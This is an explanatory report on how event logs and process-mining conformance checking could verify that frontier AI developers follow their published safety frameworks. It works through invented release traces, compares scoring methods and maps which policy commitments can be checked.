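# Using operational logs to verify that AI developers follow their safety policies

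## What has to be verified, and what an event log contains

Operational logs are the records computer systems keep as people and programs use them, such as who started a job, which file changed, and when a manager approved a request. Auditors can use them to check whether bank or hospital staff followed a required procedure, and in principle they could do the same at a company that develops advanced AI. Some of these companies have published policies listing the steps they will take before they train a model further, test it, or release it. Outsiders can read the policy and later use the released model, but they can't see what happened in between.

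The people who carry out a policy know whether they carried it out, but customers, governments and rival companies do not. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that others inside the company often don't know either. They can include most of its employees, its senior managers and its board.

### Safety frameworks

Such a policy is usually called a safety framework. It deals with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or people losing control of the model. It sets out what the developer will test, what safeguards it will apply and who must approve a release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies,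 including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Nine of the twelve cover when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Nine include conditions for holding back a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Many of these commitments require one step to happen before another. OpenAI, for example, has committed not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Dated records could show whether OpenAI put safeguards in place before the release, but whether those safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently is a matter of judgment.

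Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, though that is less accurate now that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The frameworks also change often. The December 2025 version of METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy; the company released version 3.0 the following February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anyone comparing a company's records with its policy therefore has to establish which version applied on the day in question.

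### Following a policy and having a good one

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company did what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough to keep risks down. A developer can fully comply with a weak policy, and one that violates a strict policy can still end up with a fairly safe product.

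METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the second kind of judgment, or something close to it. Anthropic had argued that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR read the argument and some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic could have received the same verdict even if it had completed every procedural step in its policy on time.

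Logs can help verify only part of a developer's compliance with its safety policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation. A log can help verify that an evaluation took place on a Monday, before the approval on the Thursday, but it is poor evidence that the evaluation was good.

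### Events, cases and traces

A small invented procedure makes this concrete. Suppose a developer's framework prescribes five steps for every new model version, in this order: register the training run (T), run the dangerous-capability evaluation (E), file the safety report (S), obtain approval (A) and deploy (D). The evaluation tests whether the model could, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen. The approval step is a release gate, meaning a point that a model may pass only after it has met stated conditions; here the conditions are an evaluation and a filed report. The developer's systems might then hold these records for two model versions, M-41 and M-42:

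| Time | Model | Activity | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-03-02 09:14 | M-41 | Register training run (T) | training scheduler |
| 2026-04-20 16:02 | M-41 | Run evaluation (E) | evaluation service |
| 2026-04-22 10:30 | M-42 | Register training run (T) | training scheduler |
| 2026-04-27 11:45 | M-41 | File safety report (S) | Okafor |
| 2026-04-29 15:20 | M-41 | Obtain approval (A) | Lindqvist |
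| 2026-05-04 08:00 | M-41 | Deploy (D) | release service |
| 2026-06-08 13:10 | M-42 | Run evaluation (E) | evaluation service |
| 2026-06-11 17:52 | M-42 | Obtain approval (A) | Okafor |
| 2026-06-12 09:05 | M-42 | File safety report (S) | Okafor |
| 2026-06-12 09:30 | M-42 | Deploy (D) | release service |

Each row is an event, and the whole table is an event log. The case is the thing whose history the log follows, in this example a model version. A trace is the ordered sequence of events for one case. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) gives the definitions in compact form. An event is a tuple

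e = (c, a, t, d₁, …, dₘ)

where c is the case identifier, a the activity, t the timestamp and d₁ to dₘ any further attributes, such as the actor. A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence ⟨e₁, e₂, …, eₙ⟩ that contains all the events of one case and no others. A log is a multiset of traces, that is, a collection in which the same item can occur more than once. It has to be a multiset because many cases may take the same path. In a log of 1,391 reimbursement requests that serves as the running example in Wil van der Aalst's *Process Mining* (2012), 455 requests went through an identical series of five steps.

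Sorting the table by case gives the traces ⟨T, E, S, A, D⟩ for M-41 and ⟨T, E, A, S, D⟩ for M-42. Both versions went through all five steps, so a checklist with five boxes would pass them both. But Okafor approved M-42 about fifteen hours before the safety report was on file. The report may not have existed yet, or Okafor may have had a finished draft and been slow to upload it. The log shows the order of the recorded events but not the reason for it, so someone would have to ask. The actor column shows that Okafor also filed the report. If the framework requires separation of duties, so that nobody may approve a release based on their own report, M-42 breaks that rule too.

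Among other details, the table's four columns omit which checkpoint the evaluation service tested on June 8. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights. If training continued after that date, the developer may have released weights that nobody evaluated, and the trace would look the same. Recording the checkpoint's identifier as an extra attribute at both E and D would show whether the tested and released weights were the same.

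The table is also tidier than what a reviewer is likely to receive. Its rows would come from a job scheduler, a testing tool, a document store, a ticketing system and a release pipeline, and somebody would have to join them under one model identifier. Some steps may be recorded only in messages. Homewood and colleagues list approval emails and request tickets, separately from system logs, among the sources a reviewer could use. They also warn that staff who know reviewers will read their messages might move sensitive discussions to channels that keep no record.

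### What process mining does with a log

Process mining is a family of methods for reconstructing, checking or improving a procedure from event logs. Van der Aalst, the Dutch computer scientist who coined the term, divides it into three uses. All three can be illustrated with the objections that citizens of a Dutch municipality raised against the official valuation of their homes. Discovery builds a map of the process from the log alone, and a log of 745 objections and 9,583 events was enough to draw one. Conformance checking compares the log with a prescribed procedure and reports the differences. Of the 745 cases, 628 fitted the procedure, but 23 times officials revalued a property at a point where the procedure did not allow it. Enhancement adds information from the log, such as waiting times, to an existing map. The time from preparation to final judgment averaged about 203 days. Van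 der Aalst adds that municipal employees often bypassed the workflow system, because administrators could change the status of a case by hand.

Conformance checking is the use that matters most for safety frameworks. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), it requires an event log and a model of the intended process, which can come from an outside regulation or an internal guideline. Companies already use it to monitor compliance with regulations. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people interpret the regulation, turn it into a prescriptive process model and compare the recorded events with that model. The interpretation is the weak point, because if the model misstates the rule, even a perfect match doesn't show that the company complied.

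### Who would do the checking

A developer's internal auditors could start without giving any outsider access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes several ways to staff such a team, from using only employees to outsourcing the whole service, and includes logs among the technical information the team might examine. It also gives options for timing, from annual to continuous audits. Log checks suit continuous auditing because a program can repeat the comparison whenever new events arrive.

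External reviewers are more independent than a company's own staff but have less access. Homewood and colleagues consider six kinds: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. They rate the accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and the evaluation firms the reverse, so they suggest combining the two. Their proposals vary greatly in how much a reviewer would see. A "minimalist" review relies on documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, while a "comprehensive" one also includes system logs, which they class as highly confidential technical information. Governments can also compel reviews, through their own regulators or by requiring companies to hire a reviewer. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, large developers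 will have to retain an independent auditor of their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

How much to trust the result depends on where the log came from. In a 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Auditors rely on information supplied by the company at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A log that the developer extracted and handed over itself would presumably provide only one of the lower levels of assurance, even if it showed no problems.

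### Where the idea came from, and how far it has got

The call for such records predates most safety frameworks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, argued that developers escaped accountability for their claims because AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation. It proposed audit trails, logs from which someone can trace what a system did in operation and, ideally, how its developers designed and tested it. It cited as precedents the flight data recorders in commercial aircraft and IEC 61508, a safety standard used in nuclear power and other industries. AI had no equivalent standard, and the report recommended that standards bodies write one with industry and academia. It noted that developers could already log code changes and training runs and keep every output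 of a model.

Pery, Rafiei and colleagues, including van der Aalst, proposed a method for reading such records in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* (2021), just after the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act. They argue that complying with the act would involve research teams, lawyers, data scientists, sales staff and outside authorities, each with its own systems, so no single person would see the whole process. Event logs from all those systems could make it visible. They go through the draft's articles on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and quality management, and suggest what process mining could do for each. For data governance, for example, a conformance check would find the processes that broke the rules and trigger an alert.

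Conformance checking is well suited to verifying that a company kept the required records. Pery and colleagues also want to use it to verify that human oversight is effective, but a log normally doesn't hold enough information for that. An event can show that a person signed, but not whether they thought about the decision. They argue that the method would help, but their paper includes no event log or test. The paper is also about the act's "high-risk" uses of AI in fields such as hiring and law enforcement, whereas a frontier developer's framework deals with catastrophic risks from its most capable models.

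Later work has not filled the gap. *A BPM methodology for Artificial Intelligence Compliance* (Amantea, Governatori and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for the final AI Act, which it describes as theoretical and illustrates with the scheduling of radiology patients. It also points out that nobody can analyse the conformity of a process that leaves no logs, which is true in any field. ABBYY, the software company where Pery worked, has promoted process mining to banks for AI compliance in a white paper. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of applying process mining to a frontier developer's own records of training, evaluation and release.

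The two closest published papers address related problems. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to AI agents, treating each call that an agent makes to a software tool as an event. In one example, an agent answers the same question about a piece of code in two runs. The answers are identical but the traces differ, so a test of the answer alone cannot tell the runs apart. The events are the model's actions, though, not those of the company that built it. *Defining and executing temporal constraints for evaluating engineering artifact compliance* (2023) is more relevant because it concerns safety-critical engineering, where standards such as the car industry's ISO 26262 govern how companies develop their products. The researchers took ordering rules from an industrial partner's development process and used them to check a replay of more than 57,000 changes to engineering documents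 and other work products, from 267 runs of such processes. They tested whether the check ran fast enough to give engineers timely feedback, not how many real violations it would catch.

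## How conformance checking compares a log with a prescribed procedure

Conformance checking methods differ mainly in how they represent the prescribed procedure and how they handle deviations from it in the log. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* groups the most prominent methods into token-based replay, trace alignment and rule checking.

The invented five-step procedure (register, evaluate, report, approve, deploy, or T, E, S, A, D) is small enough to try all three methods by hand. A release that nobody approves leaves the trace ⟨T, E, S, D⟩, and one approved only after deployment leaves ⟨T, E, S, D, A⟩. Any sensible method should flag both traces.

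### Token-based replay

Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst devised token-based replay, which plays a trace on a Petri net, a kind of diagram of the procedure. A Petri net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for activities. An activity may happen only if every place with an arrow into it holds a token. It consumes those tokens and produces a new one in each place that its own arrows lead to. Petri nets can also represent choices and parallel steps, but this procedure is a straight line:

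start → **T** → p₁ → **E** → p₂ → **S** → p₃ → **A** → p₄ → **D** → end

A single token begins in "start". Registering the run moves it to p₁, the evaluation moves it to p₂, and so on. A token in p₄ means the model is approved but not yet deployed. The procedure does not allow deployment (D) without that token.

The log may of course show that D happened anyway. The program then inserts the token that D needed, notes that it had to, and carries on. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, set out the four counters it keeps. The number of produced tokens, p, includes the one in "start". The number of consumed tokens, c, includes the one that the program takes out of "end" when the case is over. The missing tokens, m, are those it had to insert, and the remaining tokens, r, are those left lying in the net afterwards. Fitness,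 the score for how well the trace agrees with the procedure, is then

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

For a release that follows the procedure, p = c = 6 and m = r = 0, so fitness is 1.

In the release without approval, T, E and S bring the token to p₃. The next event is D, which requires a token in p₄, so the program inserts one (m = 1). D consumes it and produces a token in "end", which the program removes. The token in p₃ remains because no approval event consumed it (r = 1). The net produced five tokens, one at the start and one for each of the four events, and consumed five. Fitness is ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.80.

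With the late approval, the replay is the same through D. A then consumes the token left in p₃ and produces one in p₄, where it stays. As before, one token was missing and one remains, but the additional event raises both p and c to 6. Fitness is therefore 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

Replay therefore gives a slightly better score to the release that got its approval afterwards. That release may deserve a better score, but it gets one only because the formula divides the same two errors by a larger number of tokens.

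The late approval also shows a known weakness of the method. In a procedure without parallel steps, the net should never hold more than one token. Here the insertion left it with two, and the extra token let the late approval replay as if it were allowed. When a case departs badly from the procedure, the net can fill with so many inserted tokens that almost any event can replay, and the score comes out too high. This is called token flooding. Berti and van der Aalst reduce it by removing the tokens that have gone unused the longest. On a log of 150,370 road-traffic cases, this lowered replay fitness from 0.816 to 0.791, the same as the trace alignment result.

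A more basic limitation is that replay repairs each error as soon as it finds it, without looking ahead. It may therefore miss the smallest set of errors that would explain the trace (García-Bañuelos, van Beest and colleagues, *Complete and Interpretable Conformance Checking of Business Processes*).

### Trace alignment

Trace alignment looks for that smallest set. The program searches for the permitted trace that is closest to the recorded one and lays the two side by side. For the skipped approval the result is:

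| Log | T | E | S | – | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | T | E | S | A | D |

Each column is a "move". Where both rows show the same activity, the log matches the procedure and there is no penalty. A gap in the upper row is a model move, meaning that the procedure required a step the log doesn't contain. A gap in the lower row is a log move, meaning that the log contains a step the procedure didn't allow at that point. The usual scheme assigns a penalty of 1 to each model move or log move, so the skipped approval has a penalty of 1.

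The program converts the number of mismatches into a score, called fitness, by comparing it with a worst case in which no recorded event matches a prescribed step. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) describes this worst case as moving only in the log and only in the model, never in both together. Four recorded events and five prescribed steps give a worst case of 9 mismatches, so a single mismatch gives a fitness of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

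The late approval costs 2:

| Log | T | E | S | – | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | T | E | S | A | D | – |

The worst case is now 5 + 5 = 10, and fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. Alignment therefore ranks the two violations in the opposite order from replay. It counts a late approval as two errors, because the approval is missing from where it belongs and appears where it doesn't, but counts a release without any approval as only one.

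Neither ranking is a good measure of danger, because in both cases the public received a model that nobody had cleared. A developer could improve its score by never recording the late approval, so using this measure in an audit would create a bad incentive.

The late approval also has a second alignment that costs 2. It matches the approval and treats the deployment as the misplaced step, with D as a log move before A and a model move after it. Because the two alignments cost the same, the cost can't be used to determine whether the approval was late or the deployment was early. García-Bañuelos and colleagues note that some versions of the method return all the lowest-cost alignments, while others return only one, which is faster but may miss differences.

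Fitness can be calculated from an alignment in more than one way. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) divides the number of matching moves by the number of all moves, and gets 2/4 in a similar example where a purchase is approved at the wrong point in the sequence. By that formula, the late approval for a model scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the skipped approval scores 4/5. A fitness figure in an audit report therefore means little unless the auditor also states the formula.

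Setting larger penalties for important steps is an obvious but incomplete remedy. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) explains that penalties may depend on the activity, since leaving out one step can be harmless and leaving out another disastrous. Suppose an auditor sets the penalty for a missing approval at 10. The run that skipped approval now has a penalty of 10 out of a possible 18, and its fitness falls from 0.89 to 0.44. But the fitness of the run with the late approval rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The program always chooses the explanation with the smallest total penalty, so it now treats the deployment as early rather than the approval as missing. The penalty for that is still 2, while the maximum has risen to 19. The auditor would also have to raise the penalty for a misplaced deployment, and then check for other explanations that avoid the larger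 penalties.

### Rules in temporal logic

The third approach doesn't need the whole procedure. It states single requirements, such as "no deployment before approval", and tests each trace against them. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about order in time, and Declare is a language of ready-made templates for such statements. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives the template needed here, "precedence". With A for approval and D for deployment it becomes

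G(D → O A)

G means "at every point in the trace" and O means "at this point or some earlier one", so the rule is that whenever a deployment occurs, an approval must already have occurred. Both traces break the rule at the same event, D, because neither contains an approval by then. The check does not score the violations or rank them by severity.

The table adds three more traces to the ones worked out above, among them that of M-42 from the invented log.

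| Trace | What happened | Replay fitness | Alignment fitness | "No D until A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨T, E, S, A, D⟩ | Procedure followed | 1.00 | 1.00 | Holds |
| ⟨T, E, S, D⟩ | Approval skipped | 0.80 | 0.89 | Broken |
| ⟨T, E, S, D, A⟩ | Approval after deployment | 0.83 | 0.80 | Broken |
| ⟨T, E, A, S, D⟩ | Approval before the report (M-42) | 0.83 | 0.80 | Holds |
| ⟨T, S, A, D⟩ | Evaluation skipped | 0.80 | 0.89 | Holds |
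| ⟨T, E, E, S, A, D⟩ | Evaluation run twice | 0.86 | 0.91 | Holds |

M-42's deviation may only reflect a slow upload, yet M-42 gets the same two scores as a model released before it was approved. The rule distinguishes these two cases, but a release that skipped the evaluation can still satisfy the rule, because it covers only A and D. Detecting a skipped evaluation requires another rule, "no S until E", and detecting M-42's deviation requires "no A until S".

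Rules can also set conditions on attributes other than order, such as who performed an activity. The same 2024 paper does this with MP-Declare, an extension of Declare. An auditor could use it to test for separation of duties. The simple Petri net and the plain alignment above would not detect that Okafor carried out both steps for M-42, because they use only the names and order of the activities.

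Under plain precedence, one approval covers every later deployment in the same case. If the framework requires a new approval before each deployment, the auditor needs the stricter "alternate precedence" template.

Short formulas are also easy to get wrong. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a booking office where customers must pay before they get a ticket. It writes this rule in an older form with the operator "until", which should require that the customer either gets no ticket until paying or never gets a ticket at all. The formula in the text has "never pays" in place of "never gets a ticket", presumably a misprint. Read literally, it accepts a customer who takes a ticket and never pays, which is like an AI company skipping a required approval. Anyone writing such a rule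 should test it on a few invented violations before trusting it, especially since real policy clauses are seldom this simple.

### Rare violations and the choice of method

The examples so far concern single releases. The problems they show get worse when a company reports one figure for a whole year's log, as it would be tempted to do.

Suppose a developer makes 100 releases, follows the procedure in 99 and skips approval in one. Berti and van der Aalst compute replay fitness for a log by adding up each counter over all its traces. The 99 compliant releases each produce and consume six tokens, and the other produces and consumes five, so p = c = 599. The skipped approval results in one missing and one remaining token, so m = r = 1. Fitness for the log is 1 − 1/599, or about 0.998. The alignment score, with a total cost of 1 against a worst case of 999, is about 0.999. Both scores would be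 the same however dangerous the unapproved model was.

The dilution is deliberate. Syring and colleagues test measures of this kind against a list of desirable properties, and one widely supported property is that adding conforming traces must never lower the score. This is reasonable for measuring how well a procedure describes ordinary work, but for a safety framework it means that routine releases can hide one that broke the procedure. With 999 good releases the score would be 0.9998, and a developer could reach that without dishonesty by counting every minor update as a release.

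A more detailed procedure also makes a violation lower the score less. If a procedure has n steps in a row and someone skips one, replay fitness is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.80 for five steps and 0.98 for fifty. A developer that breaks its evaluation into many small recorded steps therefore makes a missing approval look less serious. Adding another violation can even raise the score. A log that contains only the trace with the skipped approval has a fitness of 0.80, and adding a trace with a late approval raises the pooled score to 0.82. Syring and colleagues list "adding non-conforming traces should not raise the score" among the properties that researchers dispute, because a measure that gives partial credit can hardly guarantee it.

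A partial remedy is to count whole traces. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) reports the share of traces that replay with no missing and no remaining token, alongside the pooled score. For the 100 releases that share is 99 per cent, so the reader can see that one release did not replay cleanly. But someone still has to find out which release it was and what the AI model could do.

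A rule therefore works better for checking a release gate. The condition must hold for every release, so the check should list the releases that broke it. The auditor should not reduce that list to a percentage.

Rule checking, though, catches only what somebody thought to forbid. De Giacomo and colleagues describe Declare as "open" because people may do the work in any order that satisfies the constraints, whereas a conventional process model forbids everything outside its listed paths. In the last line of the table, a developer ran the evaluation twice before filing its report. The first run may have crashed, or someone may have disliked the result and tried again with different settings. The repeated run breaks none of the procedure's precedence rules, so rule checking finds no violation. Trace alignment marks one of the two evaluations as a log move, a step with no counterpart in the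 procedure, and an auditor can then ask about it.

Alignment is therefore the better choice for finding unexpected detours, and its list of moves is much more useful for this than its score. García-Bañuelos and colleagues observe that there are often too many aligned traces for anyone to read them all. Their own method summarises the differences across traces in sentences. For a log of loan applications where the income check was sometimes missing, it reports that this task is optional in the log, whereas alignment would return a separate pair of traces for each variation. A developer with a few dozen releases a year could read the alignments directly. Replay is still useful for quickly screening very large logs to find the cases that deserve a closer look.

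### Checking afterwards and checking live

All of these methods work on finished cases. An auditor can check last year's log and report what went wrong, but by then the unapproved model has been in use for months. The alternative is to test each event as it arrives. The practical reason to do this, given by Schuster and Kolhof (2021) in *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation*, is that somebody can still intervene.

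An ordinary alignment treats the remaining steps of an unfinished case as missing. If a model version's trace so far is ⟨T, E⟩, its alignment has a cost of 3 for the absent report, approval and deployment, although nobody has done anything wrong. A live check therefore uses a prefix-alignment, which compares the events so far with the beginning of a permitted trace. For ⟨T, E⟩, this gives a cost of 0.

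Prefix-alignments can be lenient while a case is still open. When the deployment without approval is logged, the deviation score correctly rises to 1. When the late approval follows, the score stays at 1, because the procedure could still finish properly with a second deployment. It rises to 2 only when someone closes the case. A live score and a year-end score for the same release may therefore differ even if both programs are correct.

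Rules handle unfinished cases more neatly. De Giacomo and colleagues classify a rule as satisfied or violated, either temporarily or permanently, which gives four verdicts instead of two. "No D until A" starts out temporarily satisfied, since a premature deployment could still violate it. It becomes permanently satisfied if approval comes first and permanently violated if deployment comes first, even if approval follows. A program applying the rule only has to store which of these three states each model version is in.

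Other rules can't be definitively judged while the case is open. One example is "every registered training run must eventually get an evaluation". After T the rule is temporarily violated, and it can stay that way for a year because the evaluation might still happen. A live monitor can raise a definite alarm about a missing step only if the rule includes a deadline or somebody declares the case closed. Safety frameworks that say "regularly" or "in due course" specify neither a deadline nor when a case closes.

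The same paper's monitor has two other features that would be useful to a developer. It can check all the rules together and detect a conflict between them before any one of them is broken. In the booking example, a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and a customer who has cancelled must not. Once someone has paid and then cancelled, nothing that happens later can satisfy both rules, so the monitor immediately reports a permanent violation. It can also track compensation rules, which state what must happen after another rule has been broken. For example, a customer who holds a ticket for a cancelled booking must return it. If a developer released a model without approval, the equivalent might be to withdraw it and tell the board.

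A monitor can also list which activities would cause a permanent violation if they happened next. If the release pipeline checks that list before it deploys anything, it can block a violation instead of only reporting it afterward. This check covers only releases that go through the pipeline, and an engineer with direct access to the servers could bypass it.

### The cost of computing alignments

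Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. The program builds a graph with a node for every combination of a position in the trace and a state of the procedure, assigns a penalty to each move, and searches for the path to the end with the lowest total. When a procedure has many parallel branches, the graph becomes very large.

Berti and van der Aalst timed their improved replay against alignment on a log from the BPI Challenge 2018, a process-mining competition. Replay took 145.8 seconds and alignment took 8,427.2 seconds, or about two hours and twenty minutes. The log had 43,809 cases, which followed 28,457 distinct paths. On the 2019 log, which had almost six times as many cases but fewer than half as many distinct paths, alignment took ten minutes. Cases that follow the same path need only one computation between them, so alignment time depends more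 on the number of distinct paths than on the number of cases.

Schwanen and van der Aalst proved that, in general, the problem is PSPACE-complete on safe and sound workflow nets, the kind of Petri net that process mining normally uses, and NP-complete on process trees, a simpler way of writing procedures. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and no known algorithm solves either kind in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time when each activity appears only once in a process tree, as in the five-step procedure.

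A developer's release records should therefore be easy to check, since there are few cases and each has perhaps a few dozen events. The amount of computation would matter for much more detailed logs, such as one that records every job on a training cluster.

Live checking has to produce a result before the next event arrives. Many live methods use approximations, and Schuster and Kolhof warn that these can report deviations that aren't there. As *I Will Survive* (2022) explains, an approximate alignment is a valid match but not always the one with the fewest deviations, so it can make a trace look worse than it is. Schuster and Kolhof compute exact results instead. To save time, they continue each search from where it stopped after the previous event. If the new event is the next permitted step, their program adds it to the alignment without searching, so checking a developer that mostly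 follows its procedure would take very few searches.

### The log and the world

The methods in this section all compare a log with a procedure, but none checks whether the log matches what people actually did. If an employee enters an approval that never took place, the trace is still ⟨T, E, S, A, D⟩, fitness is still 1 and the rule still holds.

*In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen, 2025) distinguishes the real process, the log that records part of it, and the model that prescribes or describes it. In its example, a parcel driver rings a customer's doorbell, gets no answer and takes the parcel to a depot. Drivers log doorbell rings by hand, and this driver forgot to. Aligning the log with the delivery procedure will show a skipped step, just as it would if the driver had never rung. Similarly, if a team at an AI company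 ran an evaluation on a machine outside the usual system, the company's log would make it look as if the evaluation had been skipped.

Analysts often assume that either the log or the model is right, but Sommers and colleagues argue that neither assumption is usually justified. They propose relaxing the alignment by examining the same events from several perspectives, such as those of the parcel, the driver and the depot in their example. If the depot's system registered the parcel but the driver's list has no delivery, the disagreement suggests which record to doubt. This helps when separate systems recorded the same event, though it still compares one record with another.

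Even logs that nobody has falsified can be too coarse to show whether a developer followed a procedure. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, mention systems that store the date of an event but not the time, so the order of two events on the same day is lost. If a developer approved and deployed a model on the same Monday and recorded only the date, the log can't show whether the approval came first, as the procedure requires. The paper's method computes the worst and best scores that the possible orders allow, here an alignment fitness of 0.80 and 1. Recording delays can also cause errors in live checks. If an overloaded system records Monday's approval after Monday's deployment, a monitor will report a permanent violation that never occurred.

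Pegoraro and colleagues also allow for logged events that may not have happened. But the calculation includes that possibility only if someone has marked the event as doubtful, and a person who invents an approval won't do that.

Cryptography could make companies more willing to submit to a check, but it doesn't remove the limit either. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2026) adapts token-based replay to run on encrypted data. The owner of the log encrypts each event and the current positions of the tokens, and sends them to whoever holds the procedure. That party computes the next positions and the counters without seeing the trace, and returns them encrypted. The researchers tested the method on a synthetic log. A developer could in principle use such a scheme with an outside reviewer while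 keeping its records secret. But only the developer holds the key, so the reviewer would depend on it to pass on the result, and the developer would still choose what events to put in.

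## Which safety commitments can be turned into checkable rules

A program can check a rule only if it is stated precisely. AI developers write their safety frameworks for people to read, and much of the wording is loose, in places deliberately. How much can be verified from logs therefore depends on what the companies have promised.

### The policies in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still listed as current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier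 Safety Framework* (2026) still appears to be at version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026.

Anthropic's policy centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

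### Six types of commitment

The commitments in these policies fall into six types, and a log can settle some of them much better than others.

| What must happen | Example | What a log can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A step must occur | Anthropic will commission an outside review of its procedural compliance | Whether the review took place |
| One step must precede another | OpenAI will not deploy a model at its "High" threshold before safeguards are in place | Which came first |
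| A step must meet a deadline | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether it was on time |
| Two people must differ | Anthropic staff can report violations to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Who received the report and, with staff records, who their manager was |
| A measured value must trigger an action | Anthropic plans stronger protections if AI doubles the rate of AI progress | Whether the action followed, if someone recorded the value |
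| Someone must judge something sufficient | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate | Who decided and when |

Logs are best suited to checking rules about the order of events, but Anthropic's policy has fewer of these than readers might expect from the invented five-step procedure. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release, so a new model can reach the public before a Risk Report covers it. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic commits to publishing a separate analysis when it deploys the model. The policy's closest equivalent to a required pre-release step is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". An auditor could look for an approval before each deployment, but would first have to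 find out which decisions count as relevant.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an ordering rule for training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify this. Someone will have to define "continuing", because a run that never pauses has no event at which a program could check for the document.

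Deadlines are also easy to check, provided the auditor notices exactly what the company promised. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers, it commits to asking them to comment publicly within 30 days, so a reviewer who takes 60 days doesn't put the company in breach.

Checking rules about people often requires records that no release system holds. People who review a Risk Report must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. An auditor would have to rely on signed declarations for most of this. Policy changes raise a different problem. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them. If the chief executive sits on the board, one person belongs to both the proposing and approving bodies, and a program that compares only the bodies' names will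 miss the overlap.

Measured triggers are harder to automate than they look because the measurements are usually partly judgments. For example, one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as achieving two years' worth of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and double the rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A program could compare a recorded figure with 81, but people have to estimate that figure and the normal rate, and then judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration and whether more is likely to follow. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". At that threshold, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to gather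 and keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for problems, which would also help with verification.

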